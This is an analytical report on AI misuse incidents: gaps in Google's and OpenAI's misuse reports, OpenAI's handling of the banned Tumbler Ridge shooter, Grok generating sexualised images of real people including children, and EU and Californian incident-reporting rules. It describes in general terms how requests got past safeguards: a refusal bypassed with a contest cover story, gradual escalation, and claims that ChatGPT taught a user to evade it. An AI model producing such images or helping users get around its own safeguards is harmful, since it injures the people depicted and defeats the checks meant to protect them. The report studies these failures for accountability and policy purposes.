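Sharing the identities of banned users is riskier because some bans are mistakes; Anthropic, for example, has reversed some of its bans on appeal. If other companies copied such bans automatically, a wrongly banned person could lose access to every leading model and would have to appeal to each company. Sharing information also doesn't let companies recall a model that people have already downloaded.

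### What Google and OpenAI leave out

Google's November 2025 report and OpenAI's of February 2026 have different strengths.

| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | The month it spotted some malware, but not when it detected or stopped the supposed contestant | Dates of some prompts and posts, but not of detection or bans |
| Numbers | No total for banned accounts or misuse | Seven cases, with no total for banned accounts |
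| Failures of safeguards | Describes how a refused request succeeded under a new story | Shows harmful output, such as a fake lawyer's membership card, but rarely discusses why the model produced it |
| Real effect | Says whether some malware could do damage | Rates influence operations and states what it can't confirm |
| Changes to models | Says it strengthened classifiers and models after most cases | Names none |
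| Proof that a fix worked | None | None |

The missing dates matter most for judging how quickly the companies react, because readers can work out only minimum times. The supposed contestant misused Gemini for several weeks. The user with the plan against Takaichi still had a working ChatGPT account about two weeks after the refusal. OpenAI may have left the account open on purpose to watch what the user did next, which would have been reasonable given how much it learned. Or nobody may have noticed the refused request until later. These explanations have opposite implications for OpenAI's monitoring, and the date of detection would distinguish them.

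Google's account is more useful to other developers because it explains the trick that worked, while OpenAI's is more useful to anyone who wants to know how much harm was done. OpenAI also admits that it can't verify the scammers' claims, which makes its other findings easier to trust. A developer could combine the two approaches with little downside. Google, for example, could publish how often the contest story succeeded before and after its fix, and how many genuine contestants Gemini refused, without repeating any prompts. Anthropic gave the first kind of figure for Fable 5, but for Gemini the public has only Miller's statement that it has improved.

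## OpenAI's banned account and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Most of the cases in OpenAI's misuse reports end with a ban. In June 2025, the company banned a ChatGPT user who had been writing about gun violence, but decided not to tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, according to Canadian police. The user had a second ChatGPT account, and OpenAI did not contact the police until after the shooting.

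### The decision not to call the police

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote in a 26 February letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. They banned the account but did not refer the case, because they saw no credible and imminent planning.

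OpenAI's threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company told CityNews that it avoids reporting too readily because doing so raises privacy concerns and unannounced police visits can distress people.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting* summarises the Wall Street Journal report that broke the story, which relied on anonymous sources. According to that report, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the police.

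Survivors and victims' families have since sued OpenAI. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Thirty complaints filed in September also allege that the team responsible for public relations overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations played any part and said the investigators report to him.

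The two sides contradict each other about who made the decision, but they may be closer on the threat itself. OpenAI's rule, which suited emergencies, required a threat to be both credible and imminent, and a credible threat is not always imminent. The attack came eight months later, so reviewers could have applied the rule correctly and still not reported someone who went on to kill.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, but it would have given the police a chance to act. They already knew the suspect. According to 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the Journal's report, officers had visited the home several times over mental health and had temporarily removed guns. A warning from OpenAI might have led them to keep guns out of the house, or they might just have added it to a file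 that already gave them plenty of reason to worry.

### What a ban can and can't do

A ban may include disabling the account, banning the same user's other accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). These measures control access to OpenAI's own products. They don't change what the person intends to do or limit their access to other companies' chatbots or to weapons.

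The ban didn't keep the user off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the second account only after the suspect's name became public. It then gave the account to the police. She didn't say in her letter when the person opened it or whether the automated system flagged anything on it. If the person wrote about violence there too, OpenAI failed both to recognise the user and to act on the content. Monitoring would not have helped if the conversations were harmless. In that case, OpenAI could have noticed the risk only by linking the account to the banned one.

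The families' lawyers also allege that OpenAI tells banned users how to return to the service, according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. In late September, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) covered an American journalist's report that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards.

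A ban takes a useful tool away from a spammer or a hacker. Someone planning a shooting doesn't need a chatbot, so the conversations may have mattered more as a warning than as a source of help. When OpenAI bans such a person and tells nobody, it gives up its best chance of noticing that the danger is growing. That isn't a reason to leave the account open, since the model might encourage the user or help with the plan, but when OpenAI imposes the ban, it should also decide who else should know.

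CityNews reports that the gaming platform Roblox had also banned the suspect's account, over a game that simulated a shooting spree, and that the suspect had posted elsewhere about an interest in mass shooters. Companies would achieve little by sharing with each other the names of people who seem violent, because they could only ban more accounts. The police can at least combine a company's report with what they know about a person's life offline.

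### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter announced changes at several points between the first flag and the police.

| Area | Change | What the letter leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Referral threshold | A user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases | When this took effect and how many more referrals it produces |
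| Contact with police | Direct contacts with Canadian police | How quickly a referral will reach local officers |
| Returning users | Stronger detection of banned users, with priority for the most dangerous | How often the system misses someone |
| Automated flags | Periodic review of the level that triggers a flag | Whether OpenAI has changed any level |

OpenAI also promised to direct users in distress to local helplines.

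O'Leary wrote that under the revised rules, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. This is weak evidence that the rules work, because OpenAI already knew how the case had ended. A better test would be to give reviewers a mix of old cases without telling them the outcomes, then count how many dangerous and harmless users they would refer.

According to the letter, OpenAI had worked with experts on its criteria "several months ago", which suggests it loosened them before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect, after getting no answer to similar questions the day before. If the looser criteria were already in force, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had previously banned. Had it done so, by its own assessment, it would have referred this account before the shooting.

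When a developer changes its rules for handling violent users, old cases still matter because the people behind the banned accounts may be as dangerous as before. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and consider referring it to the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Counting the cases that qualified only under the new rules would also have shown how far the threshold had moved.

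OpenAI announced more safeguards on 30 October. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. ChatGPT will also give teenagers less practical information about weapons. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that everyone, including historians and journalists, will get less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking.

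Ending a chat stops the model from helping, but it has the same weakness as a ban if nobody follows up. In some cases, parents can follow up by talking to their teenager or calling for help. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents when it deactivates their teenager's linked account for breaking its rules on violence, and it plans similar alerts for paused accounts.

### Governments and courts

Canadian ministers were not satisfied with the February letter. Solomon said he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out the commitments, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. The Logic reported that ministers had threatened to impose changes through two bills, on privacy and online harms, if OpenAI did not act quickly. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wanted a national threshold for when AI companies must report a user. OpenAI's chief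 executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. Fortune (2026) reported that Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

Seven victims' families sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April. On 2 September, the day the thirty new complaints were filed, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those seven cases, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). It argued that a court in British Columbia would be a better place to hear them. Gulf News notes that damages there would probably be much smaller.

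The government of British Columbia then sued OpenAI in California on 21 September. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* reports that the province accuses OpenAI of negligence, aiding and abetting the shooting, and selling a defective product. The province wants OpenAI to pay for a new school, among other costs. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said OpenAI had refused to show officials the conversations. She also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that courts can hold AI companies responsible for crimes arising from their technology.

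American states are also suing OpenAI, over broader claims about ChatGPT's safety. Florida sued first, in June. Eight states sued in October, alleging harm to users, especially teenagers, according to the French article *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*.

These cases could bring out internal records showing who decided what in June 2025. They also put pressure on OpenAI to report more people, since missing an attacker can now cost it a great deal in court. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are the ones who make money from them. He favours a legal duty to report violent threats. The law, rather than the company, would then set the threshold for reporting, but if it punished only missed cases, companies would have a strong incentive to send the police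 anything doubtful.

### The price of a lower threshold

Gulf News reports that the families' lawyers allege OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". Whether or not anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way, the problem is real, because so few people commit mass violence that even an accurate flag will mostly pick out people who would never do so.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users, 20 of whom will carry out a serious attack in the coming year after discussing it with the chatbot. An automated flag catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. Staff then read the flagged conversations. With a strict threshold, they refer 9 of the 18 flagged attackers and one in 1,000 of the other flagged users. With a looser threshold, they refer 16 of the 18 and one in 100 of the others.

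| | Future attackers | Other people | Attackers as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 20 | 100 million | 0.00002% |
| Flagged | 18 | 100,000 | 0.02% |
| Referred, strict threshold | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Referred, looser threshold | 16 | 1,000 | 1.6% |

The flag wrongly picks out only 0.1% of harmless users, but that is still more than 5,500 people for every attacker. Human review greatly reduces this ratio, but even with the strict threshold, 11 of every 12 people referred to the police would not have attacked anyone. With the looser threshold, seven more attackers are referred, along with 900 more people who were not going to attack, or about 129 for each extra attacker.

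That tradeoff might be worthwhile. If most of the 129 got a short, polite visit, many people would accept it for a good chance of preventing a school shooting. Some of the 129 may also have made illegal threats or need urgent help, so not all of those referrals would necessarily be mistakes. But an armed visit to someone in a mental health crisis can go badly wrong, and a novelist or a frightened teenager may have to explain private writing to the police. Referring seven more real attackers also wouldn't necessarily prevent seven attacks, as the earlier police visits in Tumbler Ridge suggest.

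A looser threshold can also make people more guarded. Suppose five of the 20 future attackers learn that the chatbot reports users and stop mentioning their plans. The looser threshold then catches 12 attackers, three more than the strict one instead of seven more. If nine of the 20 went quiet, it would catch slightly fewer than the strict threshold did when everyone talked freely. People who have violent thoughts but no plan to act on them might also go quiet, and they probably far outnumber the attackers. Some of them would miss a conversation that might have calmed them down or led them to see a doctor.

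In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) called for companies to be more open and opposed more police reporting as the solution. Companies could do both, and a sensible threshold for reporting is hard to set without figures on what happens to the people above and below it.

### The first referral figures

OpenAI said in its 30 October post that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. O'Leary's letter refers to hundreds of millions of users, so this is roughly one referral per million users or fewer. At the same pace, OpenAI would make a little over 800 referrals a year worldwide, which looks manageable for the police.

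The total isn't enough to judge whether the threshold is in the right place. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no count of arrests or charges. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but governments sent those requests to the company, so they can't serve as a baseline for OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement.

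OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. According to Rijo, OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over only what the farmer typed, not ChatGPT's replies.

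The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a man in jail for things he would never have done. The chatbot's missing replies matter because a violent sentence can read very differently if the chatbot had suggested a piece of fiction or had been encouraging the user. Judging by the dates, he was arrested around 20 June, so the referral came before the quarter OpenAI was reporting on.

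OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with a report covering the second half of 2026. It has promised relevant data but, as Rijo notes, has not committed to any particular measure. Data on the outcomes of referrals would help readers judge how many were mistaken. To judge how many dangerous people the threshold misses, readers would also need to know how often people OpenAI reviewed but decided not to report went on to hurt someone. The public learned of one such decision, in the Tumbler Ridge case, from the Wall Street Journal.

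## Sexualised images made with Grok

From late December 2025, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs and post the results publicly. In less than two weeks, Grok posted an estimated 1.8 to 3 million sexualised images, some of them of children. xAI, which makes Grok and owned X, restricted the feature in stages while regulators in several countries opened investigations. Anyone on X could see this misuse, unlike the warning signs in the Tumbler Ridge case, which were in private conversations. The main counts of the misuse come from outside xAI.

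### Misuse in public view

The Independent says the image-editing feature arrived on 29 December, while Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*, a Romanian report based on AFP, says an edit button appeared just before Christmas. Users could reply to someone's photo on X and ask Grok's account to change it, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the research group AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person prompting Grok had not written the original post. The figures include ordinary questions to Grok, but they show how easily strangers could use it on other people's pictures. In some cases, teenagers had posted photos of themselves with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina, and Grok then made sexualised versions when other users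 asked for them.

One early image, from 28 December, showed two girls who looked between 12 and 16. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that xAI said nothing for days, and that Grok generated an apology only because a user asked for one. According to the apology, xAI was reviewing the failure, but Grok's output is not evidence of what xAI was doing.

The surge began on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls xAI, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images of all kinds between then and 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 made in the previous nine days.

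Much of the harm came from how easy Grok was to use and how many people saw the results. Software for undressing people in photos already existed, so Grok gave its users little that they couldn't get elsewhere, and the misuse would count as minor by the logic of Anthropic's severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people) hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

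### What the estimates measured

Three groups examined large numbers of Grok's images.

| Source | Images examined | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, with no filter for content | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
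| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | Random sample of 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or 3 million of 4.6 million, including about 23,000 of children |

All three used AI models to sort the images. The Times and AI Forensics also checked some by hand. The Times figure is lower than CCDH's partly because it covers only women and is deliberately conservative.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH based its estimates on a sample containing 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 probably showed children. Because the sample is large, sampling error alone would change the estimated total of 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 images, and sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

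The definitions matter more than the sampling in interpreting CCDH's estimate of 3 million sexualised images. CCDH counted any picture of someone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, which would include Musk's own bikini picture, and it couldn't tell from a sample of images who had consented. The number made without consent must be lower than 3 million, though nobody knows by how much.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material and treats that number as a minimum. CCDH's count supports neither claim, since the true number could be below 23,000 and an image that CCDH counts as sexualised may not meet a legal definition of abuse material. In early January, Australia's online safety regulator said that none of the possible child cases it had reviewed so far met the legal threshold. But even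 the narrowest count is disturbing. Bouchaud checked the pictures of young people by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing, and some of the children Grok depicted looked younger than five.

None of these studies counted the requests that Grok refused, so they can't show how often an attempt at misuse succeeded.

### The restrictions and what got past them

X first limited image creation through Grok to paying users. Conger and colleagues date this change to 8 January, and The Independent dates it to 9 January. Stricter limits followed, some of them after talks with Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

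| Date | Restriction | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 January | Only paying users can make images through Grok on X | The same edits, for anyone who paid |
| 14 January | Nobody can use Grok on X to show real people in revealing clothing | Leotards and one-piece swimsuits on X, and sexual images on Grok's own app and website |
| January, according to Ofcom | The standalone Grok service blocks images of real people in revealing clothing | Disputed |
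| By October | People in the UK can't view, make or share pornography with standalone Grok's image tools | Use from other countries |

A paywall reduces the number of attempts but not the chance that each one succeeds. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's paywall cut the number of images significantly. Payment details presumably also make users easier to trace. The 14 January change was to Grok's behaviour, and afterwards Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis.

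The app and website were a larger gap. Conger and colleagues reported in the Times on 22 January that people could still make sexual images there in private. According to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse images, had found that people used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Ofcom's account suggests that xAI closed this gap in January, so either the block came after the Times article or it did not work everywhere. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, a Reuters story from October, says Reuters had found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when told that they had not consented. It does not date those tests.

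Moving the misuse from a public feed to a private app helps the victims by removing the public audience, but it also makes the misuse harder to measure. Researchers could produce the January estimates because Grok posted its images on X, where they could be collected. Nobody outside the company can sample the images people make in private.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the images of children in CCDH's sample were still online on 15 January.

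### What X and xAI had assessed beforehand

xAI (2025) had a risk management framework, last updated in August, that covered two major categories of risk: malicious use and loss of control. xAI (2025) kept both in a new version dated 31 December, the day the surge began. Undressing strangers is clearly malicious use, so it fell within the broad category, but a category is not an estimate of how often something will happen.

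xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published in November, shows that the company had thought about part of the problem. It describes filters that reject requests for child sexual abuse material, and a test of whether the model refuses requests that break xAI's policy. Each request in the test is a single message, so the test would miss somebody who starts with a mild edit and asks for a little less clothing each time. A test of typed requests would also reveal little about a photo editor, where the harm depends on who is in the picture and whether they agreed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published three months after the surge, used the same refusal test. xAI may have tested its image tools separately, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published under the company's new name, has a section on child safety.

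The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, including X, to assess and reduce the risks that their services create. Vergnolle found that X did not mention Grok in any of its three annual reports, although Grok was built into the platform. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X or closely enough related to it. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as low risk.

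There had been warnings too. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the tools behind such images, cites a May 2025 404 Media report that Grok would remove women's clothes in public on X. In September 2025, Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* (2025) reported that xAI workers had come across AI-generated child abuse material. It quoted Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, who warned that a company without a firm line on unpleasant content would face more grey areas. According to Lawfare, technical experts and civil society groups had also told the White House that Grok's protections were below industry norms.

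A developer knowingly accepts a risk when it has identified a kind of misuse, judged how much harm could still occur despite its safeguards, and decided to go ahead. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 when it predicted before launch that people would find jailbreaks. A risk is unassessed when nobody has made that judgement, as with Anthropic's contractor platforms. A company can fail to assess a risk that outsiders have already described in print.

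The public evidence suggests that X did not assess the risk from Grok's image editing, at least in its reports to the EU. Vergnolle argues that the guardrails were deliberately left out for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She also cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, which indicate that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Both explanations could be right, because xAI deliberately accepted sexual content when it sold a "spicy" mode for images and video, but it may never have estimated how often people would use Grok to make sexualised images of strangers.

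If managers at xAI saw an estimate and launched anyway, regulators can judge that decision. If nobody made an estimate, the company needs to change what its assessments cover, or the next feature will launch without one too. Even a poor estimate would have helped. If X had recorded that it expected Grok to post about 35,000 images a day, roughly the rate before the surge, an average of almost 490,000 a day would have shown at once that the launch assessment no longer applied.

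According to the news story *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, SpaceX, whose AI unit now includes X and xAI, has since told prospective investors that the mode is a risk.

### Whose misuse was it?

X said it removes illegal content, permanently suspends the accounts responsible and works with the police. *Factbox*, a Reuters summary by Lhomedet and Tabahriti (2026), reports Musk's view that anyone who makes illegal content with Grok should face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. Musk also called efforts to stop the images an "excuse for censorship", according to NYU Stern's *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026). Ireland's communications minister agreed that responsibility lay with the users.

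Users chose to make these images, and the law can punish them for it. In Britain, a 2025 act made it a crime to create or request intimate images of someone without their consent, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools*. The British government brought its ban forward after the scandal.

But the comparison with uploading is weak, because a platform only hosts the pictures its users upload. Grok made these pictures and published them from its own account, so xAI could have refused the requests before the images existed. Punishing users is also hard on this scale, because the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from requests by 8,500 people. And removal comes after others have seen and perhaps copied the picture.

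Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety, criticised xAI for putting the feature behind a paywall instead of removing it. This criticism applies more to the first restriction than to the second, which also covered paying users.

AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), the campaign group's comments on the planned EU ban, argued that developers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when somebody jailbreaks their system, especially if they release it as open source. On this view, developers must prevent foreseeable misuse where they reasonably can. xAI would find it difficult to argue that it could not have foreseen the misuse of Grok, because a public report had described the same misuse seven months earlier.

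### Where the investigations stand

Regulators responded within days of users' complaints and press reports. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) records the regulators' first steps.

| Authority | First step | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation within days | In October, deciding whether X had broken the law |
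| European Commission | Ordered X on 8 January to keep its Grok documents, then opened a formal case | Still open in December |
| California | Attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January | Told Musk in a letter that Grok might be breaking state law |
| Canada | Privacy commissioner extended an investigation of X to xAI on 15 January | Investigating, as of January |
| France | Paris prosecutors took up lawmakers' complaints by 2 January | Investigating, as of March |
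| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January | Malaysia announced legal action on 13 January |

The British and Irish data protection authorities also opened formal investigations, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. In September, the OECD's *xAI's Grok AI Accused of Generating Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) recorded a lawsuit alleging that Grok had generated abuse images from pictures of a survivor and that xAI had failed to put safeguards in place.

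The timing suggests that this pressure worked. X introduced the paywall around Ofcom's 9 January deadline for an explanation. Andrews notes in *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban* that the wider restriction came shortly after California opened its investigation. X might have acted anyway because of the public outcry, but the order of events fits the regulators' account better than it fits a plan made in advance.

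xAI also restricted the standalone Grok service after talks with Ofcom, which had no clear power to demand this. British law covered X but had gaps for chatbots, so Ofcom could not investigate images made within the standalone service. While gathering evidence on X, Ofcom found that some pornography there was open to users who had not proved their age, and X fixed this.

The formal cases have been much slower. Nearly a year after the surge, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had decided whether X broke the law. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue under the Digital Services Act, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. The Commission's order to preserve documents runs only until the end of 2026, and those documents may be the best evidence of whether anyone at X or xAI had assessed the risk.

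### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

The scandal also changed EU law. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include a ban on undressing apps. The Council, which represents the member states, added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Record's *European Council includes nudification ban* reports that members of the European Parliament backed a similar ban the same week. The ban has applied since 2 December.

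The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider may not put such a system on the market if this is its intended purpose. A general system like Grok is banned too if both of these conditions hold:

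- The output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical changes to the system.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

The second condition makes part of the incident feedback loop a requirement for selling the product. According to the law's explanatory notes, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The European Union also expects providers to respond when people get around the safeguards. A developer that ignored a press report like the one from May 2025 would struggle to meet that expectation. Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

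However, the ban would not have covered many of the pictures that caused the scandal. The notes exclude realistic images of partly nude people that show no intimate parts or explicit sexual activity. Most bikini pictures of adults would therefore fall outside the ban, though the Digital Services Act and national laws may still apply. The ban on child abuse material uses a separate legal definition.

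The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. But 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The day after the ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing sites.

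One day is too short to judge a law, and the Commission has already asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing about such apps on their services. But Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the one that already required X to assess Grok. The new ban does apply to the AI system itself and to small undressing sites that the rules for the largest platforms don't cover. In X's case, though, the older law would have been enough to require the company to assess the feature before launching it.

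## Incident reporting under European and American law

The European Union and California require developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain serious incidents to a public authority, and a similar New York law is due to take effect in January 2027. These duties mostly apply only after grave harm has occurred, so a developer usually does not have to report a jailbreak that nobody is known to have exploited or a fraud that it stopped in time. EU rules go further than California's by also requiring developers to justify the remaining risk and reassess it when something goes wrong.

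### How a developer justifies its remaining risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the code's safety chapter, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

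Every signatory to the code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. Ordinary fraud is not one of the four. Signatories must also look for other risks, and the code mentions child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as possible sources of them.

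For each of the four, the developer defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier its model has not reached. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It also adds a safety margin, partly because people may get around its safeguards or switch them off. It may release the model, or keep it on the market, only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it as necessary, and then reassess the risk.

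The developer therefore chooses the standard and judges whether it has met it. It can give its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", so a rating like Anthropic's "very low but not negligible" would be in an acceptable form. But the developer has to defend its conclusion in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and can leave out only what national security law requires it to. In the report, it compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's abilities as fully as they can, which is close to comparing residual with inherent risk.

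The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Outsiders could not tell what evidence would change Anthropic's February rating, and this rule would require Anthropic to specify it. However, only the AI Office would be sure to see that information. The developer has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive details.

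### Monitoring and reassessment after release

Signatories must keep monitoring a model once it is on the market. The code suggests methods such as bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels and searches of public forums and known malware, but leaves the choice to the developer. The developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment. The developer can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

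The developer must update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to think that events have "materially undermined" its justification. These grounds include a serious incident, evidence that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, and a near miss, which the code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. An incident or near miss with another company's similar model also counts, so developers have a reason to follow each other's failures. A developer must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

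Anthropic's missing biological classifiers would probably have been grounds for an update, even without known harm. But the code's only deadline for updates is "a reasonable amount of time", so a developer that delays has not clearly missed it.

### Serious incidents and their deadlines

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

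- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), the Act does not require anyone to report a mere "incident". The code's deadlines for the first report depend on what the model's involvement led to.

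| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger the duty to report. A developer that takes eleven months to notice an incident can therefore still report it on time. The deadlines alone give developers no reason to search harder for incidents, so early detection depends on the separate duty to monitor, which is much vaguer.

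The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. An analysis of the cause, including any safeguard that failed or was bypassed, can follow later. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident counts as resolved only once the developer has repaired the harm where possible and taken measures to assess and reduce the related systemic risk. These rules cover most of the incident feedback loop, but the code does not explicitly require the developer to repeat the attack and show that it now fails.

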